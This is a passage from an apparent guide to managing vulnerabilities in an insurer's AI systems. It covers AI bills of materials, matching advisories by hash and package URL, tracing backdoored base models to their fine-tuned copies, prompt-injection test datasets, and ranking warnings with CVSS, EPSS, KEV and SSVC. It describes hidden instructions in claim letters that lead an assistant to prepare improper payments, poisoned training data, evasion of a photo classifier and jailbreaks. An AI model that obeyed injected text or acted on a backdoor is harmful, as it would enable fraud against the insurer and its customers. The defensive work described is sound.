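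| Image classifier | Version 7, SHA-256 hash | Public image model that the insurer trained further |
| Payment tool | 1.4 | The insurer's own code |
| Hosted overflow model | Dated version string | Outside provider, reached through the gateway |

SHA-256 is a function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, called a hash. The full inventory would also list the dozens of libraries that the server and the gateway depend on, the machines each component runs on, and an owner for every row, which is easy to leave out. According to the CVE Program's notes, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said at the July forum on AI tools that find vulnerabilities that it becomes hard to identify the right product or engineering team as the number of findings grows.

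### What each entry has to record

Different warnings identify their targets in different ways, so the inventory needs different details for each kind of component.

| Component | What to record | Warning it helps to match |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Repository, revision, hash of every file | Hash or repository name of a malicious model |
| Fine-tuned copies | Parent model and its version, training data | Weakness in the parent |
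| Datasets | Version, source, collection date, hash | Report that someone tampered with a public dataset |
| Libraries and model servers | Package identifier and version, including indirect dependencies | Ordinary advisory |
| Agent tools | Version, permissions, settings the model can control | Bypass of an approval step |
| Hosted models | Provider, version string, date of each change | Supplier's bulletin |

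The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 May, is the latest official list made specifically for AI. Its minimum elements are voluntary and fall into seven clusters: the SBOM document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. They include nearly everything in the table above, including the hash of a model's weights and the interfaces of outside services. They supplement the general minimum elements for software, which CISA and its partners updated on 29 July without adding any fields for AI.

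A buyer should ask for both lists, because a supplier could satisfy the general one and still leave out the model. CISA allows an SBOM to exclude files that aren't code, and a supplier could reasonably count a file of weights among them. The lists also differ in how they record a model's origins. CISA's dependency field links a component to another that it needs in order to operate. A fully fine-tuned model runs without its parent's files, so that field wouldn't link it to its parent. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes components that are "largely derived" from others, and asks for a model's predecessor as part of its description. However, a supplier may write that description as prose, which a matching tool probably can't interpret.

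The G7 list has no separate element for prompts or for what an agent tool is allowed to do. The group considered adding one for an AI system's level of autonomy, which it thought could help people judge the impact of a compromise, but decided against it. The insurer should still record prompts, tool permissions and level of autonomy, because a hidden instruction in a customer's letter is much more dangerous if the payment tool can act without a claims handler.

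Hosted models are the hardest to list accurately, because the insurer can't hash weights it has never received and the provider may change the model without changing the product's name. Both lists sensibly have the author mark a missing hash as unknown. CISA also wants authors to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding, which gives a customer something definite to ask about. The insurer should request a dated release of the model where the provider offers one, and log the version string returned with each answer. A label such as "latest" won't show, three months later, which model handled a particular claim.

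An SBOM from a supplier also needs checking. A digital signature proves who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but the author may still have missed components. CISA suggests looking for these with tools that analyse the finished program. Such tools can find a forgotten library but are unlikely to reveal which dataset a supplier used for training.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used SBOM formats. Software can process both, and people can read them. CISA advises organisations to accept either.

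CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Version 1.5 added a machine-learning bill of materials, whose components can be models, source code and configurations as well as ordinary software. The pedigree field can record a component's ancestors and descendants, which suits a family of fine-tuned models. CycloneDX's AI working group published a manual, the *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, in March 2026.

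SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, began as a way to record software licences. Version 3.0, from 2024, added profiles for AI models and datasets, with relationships that link a model to the data used to train and test it. The version matters more than it does with CycloneDX because the international standard that CISA cites for SPDX dates from 2021, before those profiles existed. A contract that asks only for "ISO-standard SPDX" may therefore result in a file with no place for a model's details.

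The insurer should base its choice on what its scanner can read. CycloneDX is probably the easier start for a security team, and SPDX is reasonable for a company that already uses it to manage licences. Tools can convert between them, but fields for models may be lost in the conversion. A useful test is to convert the entry for one fine-tuned model and check that its parent and hashes are still there.

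### Matching a package by name and version

Suppose an advisory, invented for this example, warns of a flaw in LiteLLM versions before 1.82.3. The team's inventory lists version 1.82.0, so the advisory matches, and the job looks simple.

Matching is no longer trivial when the advisory and the inventory use different names. The NVD's standard product names, which many of its records now lack, have separate fields for vendor, product and version, and somebody has to decide what goes in each. For LiteLLM, one person might enter the project's name as the vendor, and another might enter BerriAI, the company behind it. An engineer at the insurer may have typed "LLM gateway" into a spreadsheet. All three entries refer to the same program, but a tool that compares text will treat them as different products.

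A package URL avoids most of this because it uses the package's name in the place where people download it, so two people working separately will normally write the same string. The insurer's gateway is `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.0`, where `pkg` identifies the string as a package URL, `pypi` is the package index, `litellm` is the package's name on that index, and `1.82.0` is the version. The matching tool compares the index and the name, then checks whether the version falls in the affected range. It has to compare versions number by number, since alphabetical order would put 1.82.10 before 1.82.9.

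At the July forum, Olandt advised using package URLs in SBOMs too. An entry that identifies the original open-source component can still be matched after a company has built that component into a product with a different name. According to the CVE Program, Olandt also stressed that better data would not be enough without more support for the people who maintain the components. The discussion concerned ordinary software, but the package URL format has a type for Hugging Face repositories. The insurer can therefore give its base model a package URL, though it will find few advisories that use one.

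Not every component has a package URL. A commercial product may have only a standard product name, and in-house code such as the payment tool may have neither identifier. Both sets of minimum elements therefore call for every identifier the author knows.

The insurer should also check the dependencies of the software in its inventory. LiteLLM is a Python library as well as a gateway, and another department may have installed it unknowingly as part of an agent toolkit. However, a product can contain a flawed library without being vulnerable. Suppliers can announce this in a format called VEX, which records a product's status for a particular flaw. If the model server's developers publish such a notice and the insurer trusts their analysis, it can avoid an unnecessary upgrade.

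### Matching a model file by its hash

Suppose that a threat-intelligence feed lists the hash of a malicious image model. A data scientist at the insurer downloaded that file months ago as a possible starting point for the image classifier, renamed it `damage-test-2` and left it on a training machine. A search by name would miss the file, but renaming it didn't change its contents or its hash, so the team can find it by comparing the feed's hash with those of all the model files it stores.

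The comparison fails if the two sides use different hash functions. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a list of malicious files from Hugging Face with hashes in SHA-1, an older function. A SHA-1 hash can't match a SHA-256 hash of the same file, and neither can be converted into the other. The insurer needs to compute SHA-1 hashes from the files themselves, which is a good reason to keep copies of models it has stopped using. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks authors to name the hash function alongside the value.

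Teams also need to decide which files to hash. A large model usually consists of several weight files plus configuration files and sometimes code, so a single hash for "the model" is ambiguous. The malicious models in the list have one hash for a PyTorch file and another for a pickle file. PyTorch, a common framework, normally stores a model as an archive with a pickle file inside, and repacking the archive can change its hash without changing the harmful code. A scanner that hashes both the archive and the pickle file is more likely to find a match. Converting weights to a safer format also changes their hash, so the inventory should keep the hashes of both the original download and the converted file.

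### Tracing a warning about a base model to its copies

Finally, suppose researchers report a backdoor in release 2 of the insurer's base model. The insurer no longer uses the base model directly. It uses `claims-summary` and `claims-letters`, which have different names and, because training changed their weights, different hashes. Searching the live servers for the base model's name or hash would find nothing.

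The team has to follow the parent field in the inventory instead. It looks up every model whose parent is release 2, then every model whose parent is one of those, and continues until it finds no more. Here it finds the two copies and an old version of `claims-summary` that engineers kept in case they needed to roll back. The image classifier has a different parent, so this warning doesn't apply to it. The team must ask the provider about the hosted overflow model.

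Unlike the LiteLLM match, this one leaves it uncertain whether the copies are affected, because a backdoor may or may not survive further training. The team should mark both copies as possibly affected until somebody has tested them. A model can also inherit a weakness through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes distillation in a model's lineage. A distilled model may share no weights with its parent, so a written record may be the only evidence of the connection.

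The warning must also identify the model precisely. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a dedicated database of AI vulnerabilities, supported by AI bills of materials. Each record would have 15 fields, including the model, the root cause and the affected products. The structure is sensible, but the paper's own example shows how hard the fields are to fill in. For an attack that reveals whether somebody's data was in a training set, it gives the model's name as "Google Prediction API & Amazon ML", its version as "2017", and the affected products as Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Millions of customers use those two clouds, and almost none of them could tell from this record whether their model was vulnerable. Fazelnia and colleagues acknowledge that mapping a vulnerability to specific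 AI products may need more research.

### Hashes, repository names and network addresses

The hash in the second match is an indicator, but few public indicators concern AI components. Krawczyk and colleagues consider the known lists of malicious models reliable in some cases but find that they cover very little. The lists contain three main types of entry.

File hashes give the fewest false alarms, since two different files practically never share one by accident. Repository names, such as `glockr1/ballr7` on Hugging Face, are useful for searching download logs, even if the site has since removed the repository. A repository's contents can change under the same name, so the insurer should also record which revision it downloaded. An attacker can easily open a new account, so blocking an old name does little to prevent the next attack.

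Network addresses go out of date fastest. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce four that the Chinese security company NSFOCUS examined after finding nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user. Two belonged to a German hosting company, and NSFOCUS had last recorded an attack from one in December 2019 and from the other in October 2022. The other two belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea and had no attack dates. Hosting companies reassign their addresses, so a team that blocks one today may cut off an innocent customer. Searching old logs for the address around the time of the attack is better.

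A match on any of these is a good reason to investigate, but finding no match is poor evidence that a model is safe, because most malicious models have probably never been listed.

### Why one changed byte defeats an exact hash

Hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed so that any change to a file, however small, gives an unrelated hash. An exact hash is therefore excellent for checking that a download arrived intact, but attackers can evade it very easily. An attacker can slightly alter one of a model's billions of weights, which leaves its behaviour practically the same, and upload the file again with a hash that is not on any list.

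Similarity hashing is meant to give similar results for similar files. Krawczyk and colleagues review several methods, most of them from the analysis of malicious software:

- **TLSH** counts short patterns of bytes throughout a file and condenses the counts into a short digest. Two digests have a distance between them, and a small distance means that the files have similar patterns.
- **LZJD** breaks each file into a set of byte sequences and compares the two sets. The similarity is the number of sequences in both sets divided by the number in either. If two files have 1,000 different sequences between them and share 800, the result is 0.8.
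- **Deep hashing** first extracts features of a model, such as its architecture, its weights or the way it splits text into pieces. A neural network then turns them into a short binary code. The distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2.

Krawczyk and colleagues suggest looking for an exact match first, then using similarity hashes to find modified copies. They expect this to detect even unfamiliar malicious models that resemble known ones. But in March 2026 they left the design and testing of indicators for AI to future research, and the successes they cite for TLSH and LZJD were with other kinds of file.

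The methods may not work as well on models. A backdoored copy of a popular model may resemble the clean original as closely as thousands of legitimate copies do, because the attacker changed as little as possible. A high similarity score would then show that two models are related, which is useful for tracing ancestry, but not that either is malicious. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change most of the weights slightly, so a method that looks at bytes might miss the relationship. Deep hashing may cope better with that, but it relies on a neural network, which an attacker could in principle defeat with an evasion attack.

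The case for similarity hashing is stronger when the threat is ordinary code inside a model file. A few hundred bytes of harmful code would hardly affect the digest of a file with several gigabytes of weights, so a scanner should extract the code and hash it separately. Experience with malicious software applies directly to that task. Before the insurer blocks any model based on a similarity score, it should test how often the tool is wrong on models it knows to be related and models it knows to be unrelated.

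### Why prompts and altered images make poor indicators

Adding the text of a prompt injection to a blocklist may not stop the next attempt, because an attacker can reword the text in seconds, translate it or ask a language model for a hundred versions. One public collection that Krawczyk and colleagues list contains 199 prompts for getting around a model's restrictions, and 129 of them are paraphrases of the other 70. A filter that looks for the exact wording of those 70 could miss all 129 paraphrases.

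Evasion inputs have the same weakness. Someone who wants the insurer's classifier to accept an edited photograph can alter it slightly differently for every claim. Even without deliberate changes, two photographs of the same printed pattern will have different hashes because the light and angle are never identical.

Some traces of these attacks last longer. An injected instruction may tell the model to send data to a particular web domain, which the attacker must keep working to receive the data. The domain is therefore a better indicator than the sentence around it. The exact text is still worth searching for once in the insurer's document index, because attackers reuse successful prompts and a match would identify the letter that carried it. After that, the text is most useful as a test case that the team can run alongside reworded versions whenever the assistant changes.

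### How good the prompt-injection datasets are

Public datasets can supply many more test cases. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, HiddenLayer recommended four datasets, advised caution with two and advised against five. The table lists five datasets in addition to the two described earlier.

| Dataset | Samples | HiddenLayer's rating | Main strength or problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Attack Dataset | 3,750 | Recommended | Combines harmless inputs with several kinds of injection |
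| Prompt Injection Safety Dataset | 60,000 | Recommended | Labels injections separately from direct requests for harmful behaviour |
| Deepset Prompt Injections | 662 | Use with caution | Concentrates on politically biased prompts |
| Prompt Injection Cleaned Dataset | Not given | Not recommended | Repackages HackAPrompt, with unreliable labels at harder levels |
| MOSSCAP Prompt Injection | Not given | Not recommended | Has no labels and many repetitive entries from a hacking game |

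Bad labels make test results misleading. If a dataset marks an attack as harmless, a filter that correctly blocks it will be scored as wrong. HiddenLayer found a related problem in one large dataset, where some of the supposedly harmless samples could still lead a model to produce toxic output. Repackaged data makes scores too high. A developer who trains a filter on HackAPrompt and tests it on the "cleaned" version is testing it on examples from its training data.

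The ratings help shorten the list, but they are the opinion of one vendor, HiddenLayer, which sells products for securing AI. Someone at the insurer should read a few dozen samples from any dataset before relying on it. One recommended collection covers seven European languages and might suit an insurer whose customers don't all write in English, although the injections in it are short and simple.

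None of the descriptions covers instructions hidden in long documents, which would be the easiest way for an attacker to reach the claims assistant. The insurer will have to write some of those tests itself. It could take ordinary claim letters, insert instructions at different points, and record how often the model tries to prepare an improper payment.

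## Deciding which warnings need action first

After matching its warnings to an inventory, a team usually has more tickets than it can close in a week and must rank them. Security teams mostly use four public tools for this: CVSS, EPSS, the KEV catalogue and SSVC. These tools measure different things, so they often give the same flaw different priorities, and none of them works well for a weakness in a trained model.

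### What CVSS, EPSS, KEV and SSVC measure

CVSS rates how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that could do. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), a page from a company that sells vulnerability scanning, breaks down the score for this flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source server for annotating medical images. The exploitability score is 3.9 because an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and needs no account, special conditions or help from a user. The impact score is 5.9 because a successful attack can completely compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable software, the base score is the sum of the two, here 9.8.

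A flaw's CVSS base score is the same for every organisation. It does not rise when attackers start using the flaw, or fall when a company runs the software on a machine outsiders cannot reach. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the vulnerability management newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites research that found that ranking flaws by CVSS alone was no better than choosing them at random.

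The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses over 1,400 features, with data from companies and groups that monitor attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, a team that follows EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work of a CVSS-based strategy. But EPSS doesn't account for the team's own systems, so a flaw gets the same score on a test machine as on a payment server.

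EPSS values are also easy to misread. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-59822 Details* gives a value of "0.87" for a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway and explains that scores run from 0 to 1, so a reader could easily take the value for 87%. It must mean 0.87%, because Bitsight also places the flaw at the 56th percentile, and a forecast of 87% would rank close to the top. Attackers have exploited this flaw anyway. One such case doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a flaw because of a low EPSS value.

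CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Catalog* lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. It held 1,414 entries in September 2025, and CISA recommends it as one input to an organisation's ranking. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but readers can infer little about a flaw's safety from its absence. Attackers were exploiting the MONAI Label flaw in September 2026, although it had no CVE identifier until 20 November and entered the catalogue on 23 November.

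Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. A team answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead through a decision tree to an action. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank their security updates in this way and recommended the approach to other organisations. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines the four questions:

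- **Exploitation:** is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Exposure:** can untrusted people reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Impact:** does the attacker get partial or total control of the vulnerable software?

The 16 possible combinations lead to these outcomes.

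| Exploitation and exposure | Not automatable, partial | Not automatable, total | Automatable, partial | Automatable, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

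The forensic check looks for signs that an attacker has already compromised the machine. A company outside the US government can choose its own deadlines and still use the order.

Only the organisation can answer the question about exposure. In its order *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA promises published answers to the other three questions for every CVE identifier. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found SSVC answers for only 45.8% of CVE records, so a team will often have to judge automation and impact itself.

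Tenable, a maker of vulnerability scanners, reports that 61% of actively exploited flaws in CISA's data are not automatable, and warns against concentrating on those that are. The warning is fair when automation is the only test, but it is a weaker objection to CISA's tree, in which any flaw in the KEV catalogue has a deadline of 14 days or less.

### Which AI products attackers have exploited

On 2 September 2026, CISA added seven flaws to the KEV catalogue. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) links three of the affected products to AI: LiteLLM (CVE-2026-59822), Starlette (CVE-2026-48710) and Kestra (CVE-2026-49869). The CVE numbers come from CISA's alert, as reproduced by the Czech security site Viry.cz. With eleven earlier entries that Expel identified and the later one for MONAI Label, the catalogue had at least 15 AI-related entries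 by late November.

| Product | Purpose | KEV entries | Latest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI workflows and agents | 6 | 5 August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Directing requests to language models | 3 | 2 September 2026 |
| Trivy | Scanning software for flaws | 1 | 26 March 2026 |
| Ray | Spreading AI computing over many machines | 1 | 17 August 2026 |
| MLflow | Keeping track of models and experiments | 1 | 19 August 2026 |
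| Starlette | Building web services in Python | 1 | 2 September 2026 |
| Kestra | Automating workflows | 1 | 2 September 2026 |
| MONAI Label | Annotating medical images | 1 | 23 November 2026 |

Trivy, Starlette and Kestra are general-purpose tools, so a stricter count would be 12. Starlette still matters to AI teams because developers build many Python model servers on it, often without listing it anywhere. A team should check each of these entries in the live catalogue on CISA's website before acting on it. CISA sometimes changes entries in place, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, so a saved copy may be out of date.

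CISA and Expel describe conventional causes. For example, neither the Langflow attack nor the Kestra attack involves anything a model has learned. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that attackers could run code through Langflow's programming interface without logging in. The security vendor FireCompass (2026) reports that attackers have used the Kestra flaw, which has a CVSS score of 10.0, to take remote control of machines and install cryptocurrency miners.

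LiteLLM is an attractive target because gateways like it often hold an organisation's keys for several model providers. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that attackers exploited its first listed flaw, an error in how it checked keys against a database, within days of disclosure. The second flaw let any logged-in user run commands on the host machine. The Hacker News (2026) lists versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 as affected.

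The third flaw, which CISA added in September, lets an attacker with no account invent a login header and reach the tools connected to the gateway. Debian's *CVE-2026-59822* lists 1.84.0 as the fixed version, so a team that upgraded to 1.83.7 to fix the first two flaws would still have had this one. Debian, which publishes a Linux operating system, also marks the flaw "NOT-FOR-US" because it doesn't distribute LiteLLM, so a team relying only on its operating system's advisories would have missed it. The NVD record (NIST, 2026) dates from 8 July, so teams that read it then had eight weeks before CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

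According to Intruder's summary of a report by Amazon's threat-intelligence team, suspected China-linked attackers used autonomous AI agents to find the flaw in the MONAI Label case, and the agents wrote a file to a university's server within about 11 minutes and eventually gained full control. Cases like this suggest that attackers can automate more steps than before, so earlier "no" answers to the automation question may need to be reviewed.

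CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the zero-day in medical-imaging software, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that no patched release existed, but Intruder's automated summary lists 0.8.6 as the fixed version, so a hospital should check the project's own release page.

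### How Expel arrived at 4.2%

Expel reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of AI-related vulnerabilities, based on about 770 records for ten AI tools, including Langflow, LiteLLM, Ollama and Claude. It also mentions the 1,250 records it tracks, but the percentage doesn't cover all of them. Expel counted 33 flaws with evidence of exploitation, which is about 4% of 770 but only 2.6% of 1,250.

The way Expel counted the 33 flaws is a bigger problem. It listed the top three for each of nine tools, including Claude and Flowise, and the top six for Langflow, which add up to 33. The figure of three exploited flaws for each of the nine tools therefore seems to reflect the length of Expel's lists. A fourth exploited flaw in one of these tools would not have changed the total.

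Expel also defined evidence broadly, including news of attacks, KEV entries, EPSS scores and published code that demonstrates an exploit. Demonstration code makes an attack easier, but it doesn't prove that anyone has used it against a victim. One of the 33 flaws has an EPSS score of just 0.97%. If all eleven KEV entries known to Expel are among its 1,250 records, KEV entries alone make up about 0.9% of them. That figure underestimates total exploitation, because CISA lists only the cases it has evidence for.

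Expel has a commercial interest in a low percentage because it supports the company's argument that customers need help finding the few flaws worth fixing. Its report also gives 82 records for LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, in one place and 55 in another. The finding is still useful as a rough indication that attackers have used a small share of the recorded flaws in AI software. The 4.2% figure doesn't show whether a particular flaw is safe to leave, and it doesn't cover attacks that have no CVE identifier.

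Expel also checked whether scanners from three major vendors could detect the flaws. They covered 94% of the AI flaws in the KEV catalogue, but only 60% of the 33 and 22% of those in Hugging Face's software. Expel counted only one family of detection rules for one of the scanners, so actual coverage may be higher. A team should confirm that its scanner can detect flaws in its most important AI libraries before relying on a scan that finds nothing.

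### Where the signals fail for attacks on models

Most poisoning, evasion and extraction attacks have no CVE identifier, so they have no EPSS score and can't enter the KEV catalogue, however often attackers use them. Someone who takes a missing score or entry to mean "not exploited" will rank these attacks far too low.

A team can calculate a CVSS score by hand, but no component of the base score measures how often an attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity, which is either low or high. That is too crude for prompt injection, where one wording may work in 2% of attempts and another in 60%.

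The risk from an attack depends on both its success rate and the number of attempts an attacker gets. If a hidden instruction works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five attempts and 87% for 100. Someone who can query a public chatbot all night will probably succeed, but a customer who has to file a new insurance claim for every attempt probably won't. Real attempts are rarely independent because attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why a 2% success rate can be serious.

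CERT/CC's definition of partial impact, which CISA's tree uses, includes flaws that give an attacker only a low random chance of total control. This makes sense when a failed attack crashes the target, but it is a poor fit for a language model that keeps answering after a failed attempt. A team should therefore answer "total" if an attacker can retry until the attack succeeds and would then have total control.

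For prompt injection and evasion, the team should also interpret exposure more broadly than the official definition does, and ask whether an untrusted person can get content into the model's input. An AI system on a private network might not count as exposed under that definition, but it may still read emails, photographs or web pages from strangers.

### Proposed scores for AI flaws and jailbreaks

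Two groups have proposed scoring systems to fill these gaps. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which was at version 0.8 in mid-2026, is meant to cover model manipulation, data poisoning and agents that pursue the wrong goals. It starts with the risks of AI agents. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, reports that AIVSS combines a numerical score with an SSVC-style decision tree and has an online calculator.

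The main advantage of AIVSS is that it can rate weaknesses that have no CVE identifier. But the article offers no evidence that different teams would give the same weakness similar scores, or that higher scores predict more harm. Until such evidence exists, a small team can use AIVSS as a checklist. AIVSS scores can't be compared directly with CVSS scores, because a 7 on one scale may not mean the same as a 7 on the other.

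Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, on 30 June 2026. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposes four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for
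- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many retries it takes to turn it into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find the technique

The third criterion at least accounts for retries, which CVSS does not. The first, capability gain, might have helped in a dispute earlier that month. The US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers reportedly got one of them, Fable 5, to find software flaws and write attack code. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could reproduce the demonstrations, so the jailbreak would have scored low for capability gain on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, which is a good reason for someone other than model developers to maintain the scale. Resilient Cyber suggests OWASP or another industry body.

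The scale does not measure what a model can do in a particular company's system, which is the most important question for a company that uses models. A jailbreak of the insurer's claims assistant might score low because it gives an attacker no new knowledge, yet still lead to fraudulent payments. Resilient Cyber makes a similar objection, contrasting a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on live infrastructure.

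Better scores won't eliminate jailbreaks. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who led work on the attack taxonomy, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't help a team estimate how hard it would be to find a prompt that gets through, so tests on the organisation's own system are more useful for ranking warnings.

### Four warnings at the insurer

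Suppose four warnings reach the insurer in the same week. The first concerns CVE-2026-59822 in the LiteLLM gateway. The insurer runs an affected version, 1.82.0, and has left the gateway open to the internet so a contractor can use it. The second, invented for this example, is a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in an image-conversion library. The model server's installer added this library, but the server never calls it, and the machine is on an internal network.

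The other two warnings, also invented, have no identifier. One is a research paper in which instructions hidden in long documents made the insurer's base language model misuse a tool in 30% of attempts. The other is a report from researchers that somebody has tampered with a public image collection used to train the image classifier's parent model.

Ranking by CVSS alone puts the unused library first and the gateway second, and leaves out the paper and the dataset. To use the decision tree, the team takes CISA's published answers where they exist and judges the rest itself. The answers below are assumptions for the example, listed in the order exploitation, exposure, automation and impact.

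| Warning | CVSS | Answers | Outcome | Place by CVSS | Place by tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway flaw | 8.2 | Yes, yes, yes, partial | 3 days | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt-injection paper | None | No, yes, yes, partial | 14 days | None | 2 |
| Poisoned dataset | None | No, yes, no, partial | 60 days | None | 3 |
| Unused library | 9.8 | No, no, yes, total | 60 days | 1 | 4 |

The gateway flaw moves from second to first because attackers are already using it and can reach the insurer's gateway from the internet. If only staff could reach the gateway, the team would have 14 days to act. The team could reduce its exposure within minutes by blocking access from the internet.

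The paper, previously unranked, moves to second place because the insurer reads letters from anyone who files a claim. The attack arrives in a letter, so the system is exposed even though its server is on an internal network. A strict reading of the exposure question would wrongly give an outcome of 60 days. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The impact is only partial because a claims handler must approve every payment. No patch exists, so the team should use the 14 days to test its two fine-tuned copies and restrict them if the attack works.

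**The dataset moves from unranked to third.** Customers send photographs to the classifier, so an attacker could submit one with a hidden trigger. But the attacker would have to know the trigger and file a believable claim, which is hard to automate. The insurer doesn't know whether the parent model's developers downloaded the dataset before or after the tampering. The decision tree has no branch for "possibly affected", so the team should ask the developers now instead of waiting for the 60 days to run out.

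The unused library falls from first to last. It has the same 60-day outcome as the dataset, but the team ranks the dataset higher because strangers' photographs reach the classifier and nothing currently calls the library. The team should record how it established that the library is unused, because the low ranking would rest on a guess if it had only assumed so.

The order also depends on whether the assistant can make payments without a claims handler. If the insurer allowed this, a successful injection could give an attacker control of the payment tool, and the team should answer "total" for impact. The deadline for acting on the paper would then drop from 14 days to three, the same as for the gateway flaw, even though the paper and the model were unchanged.

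### Common errors in ranking

Teams often rank warnings by how dramatic the news coverage is. The attack on MONAI Label involved AI agents, a suspected foreign government connection and medical software, so a manager may well ask about it first. The insurer doesn't run MONAI Label, so an inventory check is enough to settle that question. The gateway flaw got less dramatic coverage but affects a system the insurer relies on every day.

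Dropping unscored warnings is a less visible error. A rule that opens tickets only for CVSS scores of 7 or more would have discarded both the paper and the dataset without anyone deciding to. Whoever reviews unscored warnings should answer the four questions provisionally and set a date to revisit the answers. The reviewer shouldn't invent a CVSS score to get a warning past the filter, because colleagues may later mistake it for the supplier's assessment.

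Teams also overlook what an agent is permitted to do. For each agent, they need to know which tools it can use without approval, whose credentials it holds and what data it can read. For example, an agent that can run Python code could call the image library that the model server never uses, and an attacker might be able to make it do so with a hidden instruction. Teams therefore have reason to rank an agent's open tickets again when its permissions change, even if no new warning has arrived.

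## Writing internal alerts and reporting findings outward

A ticket is usually for one engineer to fix one system. Some warnings require several people to act, or call for a change that won't appear in any scanner's output, such as having staff check photographs by hand. The security team writes an internal alert for these warnings, telling colleagues what the threat is, which systems it affects, who must do what, and by when. Control SI-5 requires organisations to issue such alerts when they consider them necessary, so each organisation needs its own rule for when to issue one.

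### When to write an alert

An outside notice often leaves out details that an organization's own engineers need. The notice for the latest LiteLLM flaw gives the version to install, but the insurer's engineers also need to know that closing the contractor's access from the internet is the quickest protection, and that the contractor will lose service until the upgrade. No supplier could have told them that, so an internal alert has to. An alert is unnecessary if the scanner has already opened a ticket for the right engineer and the usual update is enough.

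At other times there is no outside notice, because the finding came from somewhere else:

- **A research paper** describes an attack on a model that the organisation uses.
- **A red-team test**, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, succeeds.
- **Monitoring** turns up something odd, such as one customer uploading 40 versions of the same photograph in an evening.
- **A supplier changes a hosted model** without announcing it.

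The last of these is the easiest to miss. The insurer logs the version string of its hosted overflow model, but a provider could change the model without changing the string. Running a fixed set of test letters every week gives a second check. If the model attempts an improper payment in 4 of 100 letters instead of the usual 2, the difference could easily be chance. A rise from 2 to 20 would justify an alert even if the provider says nothing has changed.

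### From intake to closure

1. **Intake.** The person on duty logs the finding, where it came from and when it arrived.
2. **Check.** Somebody who knows the system tests whether the claim is true of it.
3. **Owner.** The head of security names one person with the authority to change the system or the work that depends on it.
4. **Alert.** An analyst drafts the alert, and the owner and a data scientist correct it before it goes out.
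5. **Acknowledgement.** Everyone with a task confirms that they can do it by the deadline.
6. **Closure.** The owner closes the alert once there is evidence that the action worked, or a senior manager accepts the remaining risk in writing until a set date.

The check takes the most skill. Suppose the insurer hires testers to attack its image classifier, which should flag photographs that look edited. (The figures here are invented.) The testers take 50 edited photographs and use the classifier's weights to calculate small changes meant to hide the editing. The classifier misses 41 of the 50 photographs. But the insurer has never published those weights, so a fraudster would have to work without them.

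For the check, the testers prepare the photographs using only the public model from which the insurer built its classifier. They submit the photographs through the customer upload page, which compresses every image. This time 22 of the 50 get past the classifier. Without the added changes, the classifier misses 3 of the same 50, so the attack raises the miss rate from 6% to 44%. With so few photographs, the true rate under attack could plausibly be between about 31% and 58%. That is precise enough to justify action, but not to compare two versions of the classifier reliably.

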